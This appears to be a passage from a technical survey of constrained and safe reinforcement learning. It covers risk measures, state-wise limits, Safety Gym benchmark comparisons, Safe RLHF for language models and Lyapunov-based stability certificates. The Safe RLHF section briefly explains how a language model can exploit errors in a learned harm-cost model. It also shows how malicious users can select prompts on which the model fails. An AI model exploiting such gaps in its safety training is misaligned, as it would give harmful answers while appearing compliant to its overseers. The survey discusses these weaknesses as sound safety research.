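| Point robot | 87% (4.0) | 87% (6.4) | 0% (12.1) |
| Frozen lake | 87% (0.67) | 53% (0.93) | 7% (0.96) |

Canary was the safest method overall, but it earned 28 to 38 per cent less reward than the CVaR method, which was equally reliable for the point robot. Four of Canary's 30 runs still failed to meet the limit in two of the tasks.

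The inequality does not fully explain Canary's results either. In both robot tasks, every run violated the Cantelli constraint on average over the second half of training. The median gap between mean cost and limit was 6.1 standard deviations for the four-legged robot and 5.0 for the point robot, but the constraint requires seven. A gap of 5.0 guarantees only that the probability of a violation is below 3.8 per cent. The measured rates were lower because the actual costs were milder than the worst case the inequality allows. Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on violations during training, but, like CPO's, it grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

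On the same data, a Gaussian model would have underestimated the four-legged robot's measured violation rate by a factor of two million.

Canary's estimates are more stable than those of a CVaR constraint because every episode with a cost contributes to the mean and the variance. This helps if most episodes have some cost, such as energy use. Under policy B, however, only one episode in forty has a cost, so a batch of 50 has a 28 per cent chance of containing no disaster. The estimated mean, variance and CVaR are then all zero.

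### Penalising only the excess

A utility constraint applies a function to the total cost before taking the mean. Kadota and colleagues introduced such constraints in 2006, but the optimal policies under them depend on the whole history, which makes them hard to learn. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the function max(0, G − b), the amount by which an episode's total cost G exceeds a budget b. The table shows the values of this and the other measures for policies A and B, with b = 25 and δ = 0.05.

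| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 25 | 25 |
| Value at risk | 25 | 0 |
| CVaR | 25 | 500 |
| Cantelli bound | 25 | 706 |
| Expected excess over 25 | 0 | 24.4 |

B even looks safer than A when measured by value at risk. An expected excess of exactly zero would require practically every episode to stay within budget, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance.

The method adds a running balance to the state, equal to the cost so far minus the budget. The critic, the network that predicts future costs and rewards, learns their whole distribution instead of only their mean. This distribution and the balance are enough to estimate the expected excess at the end of the episode. The primal-dual loop works as before, with the expected excess in place of the expected cost. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so the designer can choose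 the budget after training.

In the key experiment, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. An agent with a constraint on its mean cost averaged 24.4, but it went over budget in 36.4 per cent of episodes, and the average cost of those episodes was 46. Constraining the expected excess instead reduced the share of episodes over budget to 9.4 per cent and their average cost to 31.4, while reducing the reward by only 2 per cent.

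Both agents had trained on random budgets. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents only for a budget of 25, the constraint on the excess reduced the share of episodes over budget from 32.6 to 0.7 per cent, but it also reduced the reward by 18 per cent. These figures are averages over five training runs. The method as a whole has no optimality guarantee yet.

### Limits at every step

A limit on average cost can miss harm that takes only one step. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must keep a safe distance at all times, not just on average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a state-wise constrained Markov decision process, in which the cost of every transition must stay within a limit w. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise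 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the limit as h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, where h is a function of the state. For the inverted pendulum, h could be the lean angle minus 30 degrees.

A CMDP can already express such a limit, with an indicator cost and a budget of zero. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that, in practice, constrained algorithms with a zero budget do not reach zero violations. One difficulty is that no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero, so Slater's condition fails and the right multiplier may be infinite. *AutoCost* searches automatically for additional costs to train with, and the final policies had no violations in any of the paper's test environments, with comparable reward.

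*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the highest cost of any step in an episode. The agent's state includes the highest cost so far, M, and each step with cost C adds max(0, C − M) to a running sum. If the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 6, the additions are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which sum to 6, the maximum. This turns a limit on thousands of steps into a limit on one sum, which a trust-region method can handle. Reachability methods compute the maximum directly.

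Random disturbances can make the highest cost arbitrarily large, so Zhao and colleagues consider a strict limit impractical without a model of the system. They require instead that

mean + k · variance ≤ w,

where both refer to the highest cost in an episode. This variance includes differences between starting states, so a policy that does badly from one of ten positions has to leave a larger margin. The guaranteed probability of staying within w is 1 − 1/(1 + k²ψ), where ψ is the smallest variance any policy can have. With k = 10, a smallest variance of 1 gives 99 per cent, but one of 0.01 gives only 50 per cent. A designer who does not know ψ cannot tell in advance how strong the guarantee is.

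Lin and colleagues train an emergency controller instead of setting a budget. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying in the safe states for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ. They train the emergency controller to make Λ as large as possible, even if the regular controller takes the worst possible actions. The regular controller then optimises performance over the runs that stay safe. At Λ = 0.999, half of all runs would leave the safe states within about 700 steps, so this method rules out failure only if Λ can reach 1. Their convergence proof covers finitely many states and actions.

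### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

An agent could stay within budget in every run if it tracked how much of the budget was left. According to Gan and Mandal, McMahan and Zhu showed in 2024 that a policy that must stay within its budget at all times generally needs extra information, such as its accumulated cost.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes after every step according to

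z_next = (z − C)/γ.

The agent earns its normal reward while the remaining budget z is at least zero, and receives a large penalty instead once z is negative. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process without a separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. One policy can work with different budgets because the starting budget is part of the state.

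The cart from earlier, with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 2, loses almost no reward by staying within its budget on every run. It can go fast at steps 0 and 1, which leaves a remaining budget of z = 0.12. Because z is divided by γ at each step, it grows while the cart goes slowly. By step 22, z is above 1 again and the cart can go fast once more. Its discounted reward is then 5.199, compared with 5.2 for the best policy that only has to meet the budget on average.

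The growing remainder is less useful if the designer cares about the undiscounted total. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that their agent did substantially worse when it tracked a discounted balance. They suggest the division by γ also inflates early costs, so the agent has to learn to act over a much wider range of balances.

Sootla and colleagues aim for constraints that hold with probability 1, but claim only to come closer to that. With a finite penalty, an agent may still accept a small risk of going over budget. If the penalty for going over budget is 100 and an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, the expected penalty is 0.1, which a gain of 1 outweighs. An infinite penalty would rule this out, but if every policy had some chance of going over budget, all policies would look equally bad.

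### When the cost itself is wrong

All these constraints depend on the cost measuring the harm the designer wants to prevent. A designer can leave something out of the cost, just as with the reward. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) notes that it can be infeasible to write a cost function that penalises all unsafe behaviour.

One argument for a limit is that it is easier to get right than a weight in the reward. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of characters in video games, found that reward engineering works poorly for complex behaviour and instead let the designer state how often certain events should happen. Anyone can check a requirement such as "the rod may lean more than 30 degrees on at most 2 per cent of steps" by counting steps in recorded runs, whereas a penalty of 0.6 per unit of cost doesn't state a requirement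 that can be checked this way.

Separate limits also let the designer correct one requirement at a time. In another driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the car separate limits for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them. Raising only the hazard limit from 0 to 25 increased the hazard cost from 2.7 to 5.9 and left the other two costs almost unchanged. With all three limits at zero, the car still incurred a total cost of 4.3, so it may exceed even a correct limit.

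This reply answers the objection about weights but not the one about omissions. If the designer forgets that vases can break, the cost of breaking them is zero in every episode, and so is its CVaR. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* proposes learning the cost from people who judge the agent's behaviour. The learned cost is either 0 or 1, because people find it easier to mark behaviour as safe or unsafe than to give it a numerical score. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) infers constraints from demonstrations instead. With either method, the designer no longer has to list every hazard, but the method can still miss hazards that the evaluators overlook or the demonstrations don't reveal.

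## Measured results in simulated robots and language models

The proofs about constrained training mostly do not apply to large neural networks, so evidence that it works on them has to come from experiments. Most of these use simulated robots, and the results are mixed. On navigation tasks, the standard algorithms finish training over their cost limit slightly more often than within it. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models, with a cost derived from human judgements of harm.

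### Safety Gym

Most of the robot experiments build on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for agents that must respect safety constraints while they learn. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complained that researchers tested each method on different problems in different ways, so nobody could tell which was best. They proposed that researchers formulate the problem as a CMDP and test their methods on the same 18 environments.

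Each environment combines one of three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "doggo") with one of three tasks at one of two levels of difficulty. The robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. Hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins are in its way. The simulator rearranges all of them at random before each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Another nine environments have no constraints, so researchers can use them to check whether an algorithm can do the task at all.

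Each step in violation normally has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the usual limit on its total cost is 25, so the robot may spend 2.5 per cent of its time in violation on average. Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the final policy's reward, whether it meets the limit, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. The cost rate can distinguish two algorithms whose final policies are equally safe if one hit far more obstacles during training. Because it is an average, few violations late in training can offset many early ones.

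Ray and two colleagues tested CPO, TRPO (the trust-region method that CPO extends) and PPO (a simpler, widely used relative). They ran TRPO and PPO both without constraints and with a Lagrange multiplier. CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian versions, which surprised the researchers, including Achiam, who had led the work on CPO.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later reran OpenAI's code for these algorithms, with at least three training runs per result. The table shows reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's, then cost as a multiple of the limit.

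| Task | CPO | TRPO with multiplier | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| Point, buttons | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.17 / 0.96 |
| Car, goals | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Car, buttons | 0.34 / 3.65 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.02 / 0.67 |

CPO earned the most reward in every row, but its cost was two to nearly four times the limit. In the earlier experiments by Achiam and colleagues, its cost had settled almost exactly at the limit, but those tasks were simpler and most of the runs included a learned safety margin. Ji and colleagues point out that CPO's updates rely on approximations that can occasionally move the policy in the wrong direction. A low cost doesn't necessarily make a policy useful, since the Lagrangian cars in the last row met the limit but earned only 2 per cent of the unconstrained reward.

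### A larger set of tests

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the Safety Gym suite, partly because the library connecting it to its physics simulator had received no updates since 2021. They added a racing car robot, an ant robot, and new tasks such as driving around a circle between walls and running under a speed limit. In some versions the agent sees only camera images, and in others several agents each control part of one body. In another task, a pair of robot hands must throw and catch a ball while keeping a finger joint within half its normal range. The new suite also corrects an excessive wobble in the old point and car robots, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable.

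They then trained eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks. Counting the results in their table that are within the limit gives the following:

| Method | Navigation (of 20) | Speed limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 14 | 5 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 8 | 4 |
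| RCPO | 7 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 |

PCPO is the projection method of Yang and colleagues, RCPO is another Lagrangian method, and CUP and FOCOPS are related to CPO but avoid some of its approximations. Together, the eight methods stayed within the limit in 73 of 160 navigation results (46 per cent) and in 44 of 48 speed-limit results.

The speed-limit tasks are a weak test because obeying the limit reduces the robot's reward only slightly. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires varied the budget on these tasks, the reward usually hardly changed, and for some robots it fell when the budget was larger. But in most navigation tasks, a larger budget let the robot take more direct paths and get clearly more reward.

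PPO with a multiplier has a large lead on navigation, partly because some robots barely attempt the task. In six of the 14 tasks where it met the limit, its reward was less than a tenth of the unconstrained reward. On the task where a racing car had to push a box, it had zero cost and a negative reward.

The scores also depend on general learning ability, not just safety. When the point robot had to push a box, RCPO earned 5.3 times as much reward as unconstrained PPO while staying within the limit. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so unconstrained PPO must have learned this task badly.

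The Lagrangian approach again did better than CPO when several agents controlled one body. Multi-agent PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the limit on all seven speed-limit tasks, while multi-agent CPO met it on three and earned slightly less reward on average.

### Costs during training and afterwards

Despite the advice of Ray and colleagues, many comparisons report only the reward and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). These results leave out safety violations during training. Even an agent that stayed exactly at the cost limit of 25 per episode from the start would spend 75,000 steps in violation over 3 million training steps, a typical run for the navigation tasks.

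Methods can rank differently on cost during training and on final cost. Ji and colleagues also tracked cost relative to the limit during training. With PPO and a multiplier, the cost swung further above and below the limit than with CPO, and spent more time far from it. The PID multiplier of Stooke and colleagues reduced the time far above the limit while the reward stayed about the same. Yet in the final results, plain PPO with a multiplier met the limit on 14 navigation tasks, the PID version on nine and CPO on eight.

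Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether CPO is safe during training. Vignola and colleagues class it with methods that are safe only once training has converged, while Tangri and Calliess say it has worst-case limits on violations during training, which Lagrangian methods lack. Both descriptions are defensible, because CPO has a proven bound on violations, but with typical settings the bound is too loose to rule out any level of violation.

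### Scores in 2026

In a June 2026 paper, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared seven established methods, not including CPO, on 22 tasks from the newer suite. They used five training runs per task and then tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The measured costs therefore exclude those incurred during training.

Three of the methods build on PPO. One has a multiplier, one adds the remaining budget to the state (the Sauté method of Sootla and colleagues), and one ends the episode when the robot goes over budget. The other four add a plain or PID multiplier to SAC or TD3, two algorithms that need less new data because they reuse old experience. The table's second column gives the number of the 16 navigation tasks where the mean cost was at most 25, and the third gives the number where the whole 95 per cent confidence interval was at or below 25. The last two columns give results for the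 easier level of the task in which a car has to reach goals.

| Method | Mean within limit | Whole interval within limit | Reward, car | Cost, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 9 | 1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| PPO, Sauté | 10 | 7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| PPO, early ending | 11 | 11 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| SAC with multiplier | 5 | 1 | 15.4 | 31.7 |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 6 | 2 | 21.0 | 35.6 |
| TD3 with multiplier | 2 | 0 | 16.6 | 27.6 |
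| TD3 with PID multiplier | 9 | 1 | 22.3 | 29.9 |

The mean cost was within the limit in 52 of 112 cases (again 46 per cent). The intervals are wide because each task had only five training runs, and the whole interval lies within the limit in just 23 cases. For example, SAC with a PID multiplier had a mean cost of 87 ± 159 in one task with the car, so some of its five runs must have been far worse than others.

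The simplest method, ending the episode early, did best. On the car task it earned the highest reward of the three methods that met the cost limit, and at the harder level of that task it earned 6.6, twice as much as any of the other six methods. When it exceeded the limit, it was by less than one unit of cost. In several tasks its mean cost was between 25 and 26 with almost no variation, which suggests that nearly every test episode ran until it reached the cost limit. Stopping is easy in a simulator, but a car cannot safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway, so this result may not carry over to real machines.

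An agent whose mean cost is within the limit can still exceed it in many individual episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a plain Lagrangian agent as a reference. On the twelve goal, button and push tasks, it exceeded the limit in 29 to 52 per cent of episodes, even though its mean cost was close to 25 or lower on all but one task.

### How far the rankings agree

Some findings recur across papers and implementations. Ji and colleagues compared three separate implementations of CPO on the four tasks with goals and buttons, and it exceeded the cost limit in all twelve results. Early ending also did well in an older comparison. Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite a 2024 table in which early ending, combined with TRPO, earned a reward of 22.1 on the car task. This was the best result among methods that meet the limit without learning a model of the dynamics. A method that learns a model earned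 29.1.

The size of the violations depends heavily on the implementation. CPO's average cost over the four tasks was 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's implementation, 2.5 times with a second one and 1.5 times with that of Ji and colleagues. FOCOPS varied even more. Its average cost was 3.4 times the limit in its original implementation and 1.25 times in that of Ji and colleagues, where its reward was also about half as high. Ji and colleagues rank the implementations by average reward divided by average cost. This ratio favours policies that reduce their cost even when it is already within the limit, although a constrained problem only requires them to stay within it.

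The 2023 and 2026 tables both report results for PPO with a multiplier on eight navigation tasks with the same names and the same cost limit. On four of the eight, the algorithm meets the limit in one table but not in the other. For the car that presses buttons, the mean cost was about 12 in 2023 and 41 in 2026. For the point robot that reaches goals, it was about 38 in 2023 and 21 in 2026.

The rankings of the PID multiplier also differ. In the final 2023 results, it met the limit on fewer navigation tasks than the plain multiplier, but in 2026 it met the limit on more, with six tasks to five using SAC and nine to two using TD3. The learning algorithms differed between the two years, so both results may be right, but neither settles which multiplier a designer should use.

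Scores from other papers are often even harder to compare. Moghimi and Ávila Pires list four papers, published between 2022 and 2026, that change the simulator's time step or switch off the random layouts. Either change can greatly affect reward and cost.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried three discount factors and three learning rates for each established method and found that the default values were generally best. One other setting, which rescales the costs before SAC and TD3 learn from them, did improve the results on the button and push tasks.

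Changes to the learning algorithm itself mattered far more. The plain Lagrangian agent differs from the established methods mainly in two standard techniques unrelated to safety. It predicts the whole distribution of future rewards and costs instead of the mean, and it learns from ten steps at a time. On the car task it earned 36.7 at a cost of 19.2, about twice the reward of the best established method within the limit. When the car had to push a box, it earned 13.9 at a cost of 25.3, while none of the seven others earned more than 1.0. A new method that includes such techniques can therefore beat older ones by a wide margin even if it handles the constraint no better.

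### Safe RLHF

In all these tests the programmer writes the cost function, which is easy for collisions but much harder for harmful text. In 2019, Ray and colleagues included false answers to questions about medical emergencies among their examples of unsafe behaviour, and argued that a designer could learn costs from human data with the same techniques as rewards. They also conjectured that learned prohibitions would transfer better between tasks than learned goals, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

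Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that this network scores highly. With a single score, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm every time they compare two answers. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues separated the two in *Safe RLHF*. Several of them also worked on the newer suite of robot tests. Their method has four steps:

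1. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt. They choose the more helpful one and, as a separate question, the less harmful one. They also mark each answer as safe or unsafe.
2. A reward model R learns from the choices about helpfulness.
3. A cost model C learns from the choices about harm and from the safe and unsafe marks.
4. The language model learns to maximise the average R while keeping the average C within a budget, and a Lagrange multiplier λ balances the two.

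The marks in step 1 are necessary because comparisons show only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer would not change which choices the cost model predicts, so comparisons alone can't determine what budget to set. The marks train the model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, which makes zero the natural budget.

Step 4 is the primal-dual loop from the earlier sections. The score is R − λC, with a scaling factor and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

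Suppose a user asks a risky question and the model can give three answers. A full answer has R = 3 and C = 4, a careful partial answer has R = 1 and C = −1, and a refusal has R = −1 and C = −2. The full answer scores highest when λ is below 0.4, the partial answer when λ is between 0.4 and 2, and the refusal when λ is above 2. The multiplier must therefore be high enough to prevent harmful answers but low enough to keep the model useful, and the right value also depends on all the other prompts. Dai and colleagues also tried fixed weights. Very small and very large weights favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights also did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

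After three rounds of training with the method, each using new human judgements, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to about 2.5 per cent of the paper's test prompts, down from 53 per cent. People also found the final model more helpful. Alpaca had received little safety training before this, so much of the improvement might have come from any reasonable method. The comparison with fixed weights is better evidence for the multiplier itself.

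### What the budget means for a single answer

Safe RLHF constrains the average cost over prompts, so very safe answers to harmless questions can offset a dangerous answer to another, just as a robot's collision-free episodes can offset a crash. The average also depends on which prompts users send. Suppose 1 per cent of the training prompts ask for dangerous instructions, the model always complies at a cost of 5, and every other answer costs −1. The average is −0.94, well within the limit, but a user who sends only dangerous requests will get a harmful answer every time. Malicious users choose prompts on which the model fails, so the frequency of those prompts is harder to estimate than that of the obstacles a robot will meet.

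C is itself the output of a neural network. If the network gives a low cost to some kind of harmful answer, those answers count as safe, and the language model may learn to produce more of them because they earn reward. Researchers can find such errors only by collecting new human judgements, not by measuring the average cost more precisely, which is a good reason to collect judgements in every round.

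*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later addressed the averaging by penalising the positive part of the cost, max(0, C), for each prompt, so that safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. The same distinction, between weak and strong violation, appears in the theory of safe exploration, where it applies to episodes instead of prompts.

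In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues still constrain the average cost, but seek more certainty that it is within the limit. They train the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, then test it on separate data and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. The guarantee accounts for sampling error, but it covers only the average of a learned cost over prompts like those in the test, so a model that passes can still give harmful answers to individual prompts.

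## Regions of attraction when the dynamics are known

An operator can use a policy's region of attraction, but not its average cost, to tell whether a machine will recover from its current state. Engineers who know the dynamics can calculate part of that region, and sometimes all of it. With a fixed controller, the closed-loop system is x_next = f(x), with the equilibrium at the origin.

### Lyapunov's theorem

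A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number. V is continuous, zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x except the origin.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) shows that the origin is asymptotically stable if there is a Lyapunov function V around it that decreases at every step until the state reaches the origin. If V never increases but sometimes stays constant, the origin is still stable, but the system may not converge to it.

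The same idea yields a region. Take a level set, meaning all states where V is at most c. Suppose that it is compact (closed and bounded) and that V falls at every state in it except the origin. Then every motion that starts in the set stays there and converges to the origin, for two reasons:

1. The system cannot leave. A state x in the set has V(x) ≤ c. The next state has a lower V, so it is also in the set, and so is every state after it.
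2. The system converges. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit v. Suppose v were positive. The motion would then stay forever among the states where V is between v and c. These states form a compact set without the origin, and V and f are continuous, so the drop in V per step has a smallest value there, which is positive. After enough steps V would be below v, a contradiction. So V approaches zero, and the state approaches the origin.

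The level set has to include every state with V(x) ≤ c, even if these states form separate pieces, because a discrete-time system can jump from one piece to another. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs a Lyapunov function whose level sets all consist of separate pieces. The proof by Bof and colleagues covers only the states inside a ball around the origin and doesn't account for jumps out of the ball. Their theorem still holds, because steps from states close enough to the origin are too short to leave the ball, but anyone looking for a large region has to check for such jumps.

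In continuous time, the system is ẋ = f(x), and the condition is that the rate of change of V along the motion is negative:

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The motion cannot jump here. To leave the set it would have to cross a boundary where V = c, and V is falling there.

### The search for the largest level

If V falls throughout one level set, it also falls throughout every smaller one. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) points out that, for a given V, finding the region therefore reduces to finding the largest valid c. A binary search can do this by raising c when a level is valid and lowering it when it is not. The hard part is testing each level, because the test covers infinitely many states. The limit c_max is also the lowest value of V among the states, other than the origin,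 where V fails to fall.

Take the system

x_next = 0.9x + 0.1x³

with V = x². Since x_next = x(0.9 + 0.1x²), the next state is closer to zero exactly when 0.9 + 0.1x² is less than 1, that is, when |x| is below 1. V therefore falls at every state between −1 and 1 except zero, and c_max = 1. From 0.9, the system moves to 0.883 and goes on to zero. From 1 it does not move at all, and from 1.1 it moves to 1.123 and then ever further away. The region of attraction is exactly the interval (−1, 1), without its endpoints.

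*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) defines c_max in the same way for continuous time and states that the level set at c_max lies in the region of attraction. But in the example, this set is [−1, 1] and the system never converges from either endpoint, so only levels strictly below c_max are safe to use.

In most problems, the search finds only part of the region, because V may rise for a while on a path that later converges. An extreme case is the linear system

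x_next = 0.5x + 2y, y_next = 0.5y,

which converges to zero from everywhere. With V = x² + y², the state (0, 1) has V = 1 and the next state, (2, 0.5), has V = 4.25. The same happens at every scaled-down copy of (0, 1), however close to the origin, so no level is valid and the search finds nothing. With V = x² + 10y², V falls at every state except the origin, and the certified region is the whole plane. An inner estimate of this kind errs on the safe side, since every state in it really does converge. But a small estimate may reflect a poor V instead of a poor controller.

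### Where candidate functions come from

Physics often supplies a first candidate. For a hanging pendulum with friction, in units where mass, length and gravity equal 1, the energy is

V = φ̇²/2 + 1 − cos φ,

with φ the angle from the hanging position. Its rate of change is −bφ̇², where b is the friction. This is zero whenever the rod stops at the end of a swing, so V does not strictly fall. LaSalle's theorem, which Bof and colleagues state for discrete time, covers such cases. If V never rises in a compact set that the system cannot leave, the system approaches the largest invariant set among the states where V stays constant. A rod at the end of a swing moves again at once, so below the energy of the upright position, which is 2, the only such set is the hanging equilibrium. The certified region is all states with energy below 2. A rod that starts with more energy may spin over the top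 several times, but friction will almost always bring it to the same resting point, so this too is only an inner estimate.

If a designer has a linear controller, a quadratic candidate is available. Near the origin, f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is a matrix and g is small compared with x. The designer chooses a positive definite matrix Q, usually the identity, and solves the linear equation

AᵀPA − P = −Q

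for P. With V = xᵀPx, the linear part of the system reduces V by xᵀQx at each step. If the linear part is stable, a solution exists and is positive definite. V also falls for the full system wherever |g(x)| ≤ k|x| with k small enough that

pk² + 2p‖A‖k < q,

where p is the largest eigenvalue of P, q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The proof by Bof and colleagues leaves out ‖A‖, which makes the condition too lenient if A stretches some vectors. In the one-dimensional example, A = 0.9, P = 1/0.19 and k = 0.1x², and the condition reduces to (0.9 + k)² < 1. This holds exactly when |x| is below 1. With more dimensions, the bound is usually much more cautious than the search over c.

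A quadratic V can even certify the whole space. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, examine an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, a common benchmark for comparing region estimates. A solver confirmed within a millisecond that this controller brings the rod upright from every state. But the controller has no torque limit. When the rod starts at rest at 90 degrees, the controller applies almost seven times the torque of gravity, about 30 times what Perkins and Barto's motor could deliver. A large certified region on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a method.

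### Using the value function

Reinforcement learning produces a third candidate as a by-product. Suppose each step has a cost C(x) that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and let J_C(x) be the total cost from x onwards under the policy. Without discounting,

J_C(x) = C(x) + J_C(f(x)),

so J_C falls by exactly C(x) at each step. Wherever it is finite and continuous, it is a Lyapunov function.

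With discounting, J_C(x) = C(x) + γJ_C(f(x)), so J_C(f(x)) = (J_C(x) − C(x))/γ. This is lower than J_C(x) only where

C(x) > (1 − γ)J_C(x).

A policy can be optimal for the discounted cost and violate this everywhere. An example is the system x_next = 1.2x + u with a step cost of x² + 10u², which weights u² ten times as heavily as x². Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent per step.

| γ | Best control u | x_next | C(x) | (1 − γ)J_C(x) |
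|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.14x | 1.06x | 1.21x² | 1.36x² |
| 0.9 | −0.43x | 0.77x | 2.81x² | 0.61x² |

With γ = 0.5, the policy with the lowest discounted cost uses just enough control to slow the state's growth and still lets it diverge, because most of the resulting cost lies in the heavily discounted future. With γ = 0.9, the lowest-cost policy is stabilising, and J_C can be used to prove this.

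For such linear problems with one state variable, a policy satisfies the inequality exactly when it stabilises the system, but with more state variables a stabilising policy can fail the inequality. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) addresses this for linear systems with quadratic costs by adding a suitable quadratic term to J_C, which yields a valid Lyapunov function if γ is above a threshold that depends on the system. When the optimal controller does not stabilise the system, *Discounted LQR* (2025) designs near-optimal controllers that do. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a continuous-time version of the inequality, in which the running cost has to exceed the discount rate times the value by a margin, except near the origin.

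For nonlinear systems, a designer has to check the inequality over the whole level set, as with any other candidate. If J_C is a neural network's estimate, it also contains errors, so the designer has to check directly that the network's output decreases.

### Sum-of-squares programming

For polynomial dynamics, a computer can test a level set without sampling states. The method uses the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. Let D(x) = V(x) − V(f(x)) be the drop in V. The solver looks for a polynomial q(x), itself a sum of squares, such that

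D(x) − q(x)(c − V(x))

is also a sum of squares. Inside the level set, c − V(x) is at least zero, so D(x) cannot be negative there. A small extra margin makes the drop strictly positive away from the origin.

For the one-dimensional system, D(x) = 0.19x² − 0.18x⁴ − 0.01x⁶. With q(x) = 0.19x² + 0.01x⁴, the expression simplifies to

(1 − c)(0.19x² + 0.01x⁴),

which is a sum of squares for every c up to 1. This one line proves that V falls at every state between −1 and 1 except zero.

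The user supplies the dynamics, a polynomial V and the degree of q. Finding q for a fixed c is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably at moderate size. Since c and q multiply each other, the solver tests one value of c at a time, much as *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (2026) does for a ring between two levels. The output is the largest c that passes, with a proof. Some methods also optimise the coefficients of V, but then V and q multiply each other too, and the problem is no longer convex.

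The semidefinite program has a matrix with one row for every product of state variables up to half the degree of the polynomial. In continuous time, if V has degree 4 and the dynamics have degree 3, then V̇ has degree 6, and the matrix has 10 rows for two state variables, 286 for ten and 1,771 for twenty. For a fixed degree, the matrix grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of state variables, but it soon becomes too large for solvers. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add that the programs are numerically sensitive.

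Polynomials also limit how much of the region the method can find. Liu and colleagues tested a standard version with a V of degree 6 on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a common test system with two state variables. It certified 94 per cent of the true region for a mild version of the system and 71 per cent for a stiffer one. *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (2017) cites a proof that a polynomial system can converge from every state yet have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Ratios of polynomials are more flexible. According to *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016), they can approximate, as closely as desired, a Lyapunov function that describes the complete region.

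### Zubov's equation

Zubov's method aims for the exact region instead of improving a guess. It starts from the undiscounted total cost J_C, which is finite inside the region of attraction and infinite outside it. Near the boundary, J_C grows without limit, which makes it awkward to compute. Zubov's function compresses it into the range from 0 to 1:

W(x) = 1 − exp(−J_C(x)).

W is zero at the origin, less than 1 throughout the region, and equal to 1 everywhere else. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) describes this boundedness as a numerical advantage, because a computer can solve for W on any convenient set of states before the region is known.

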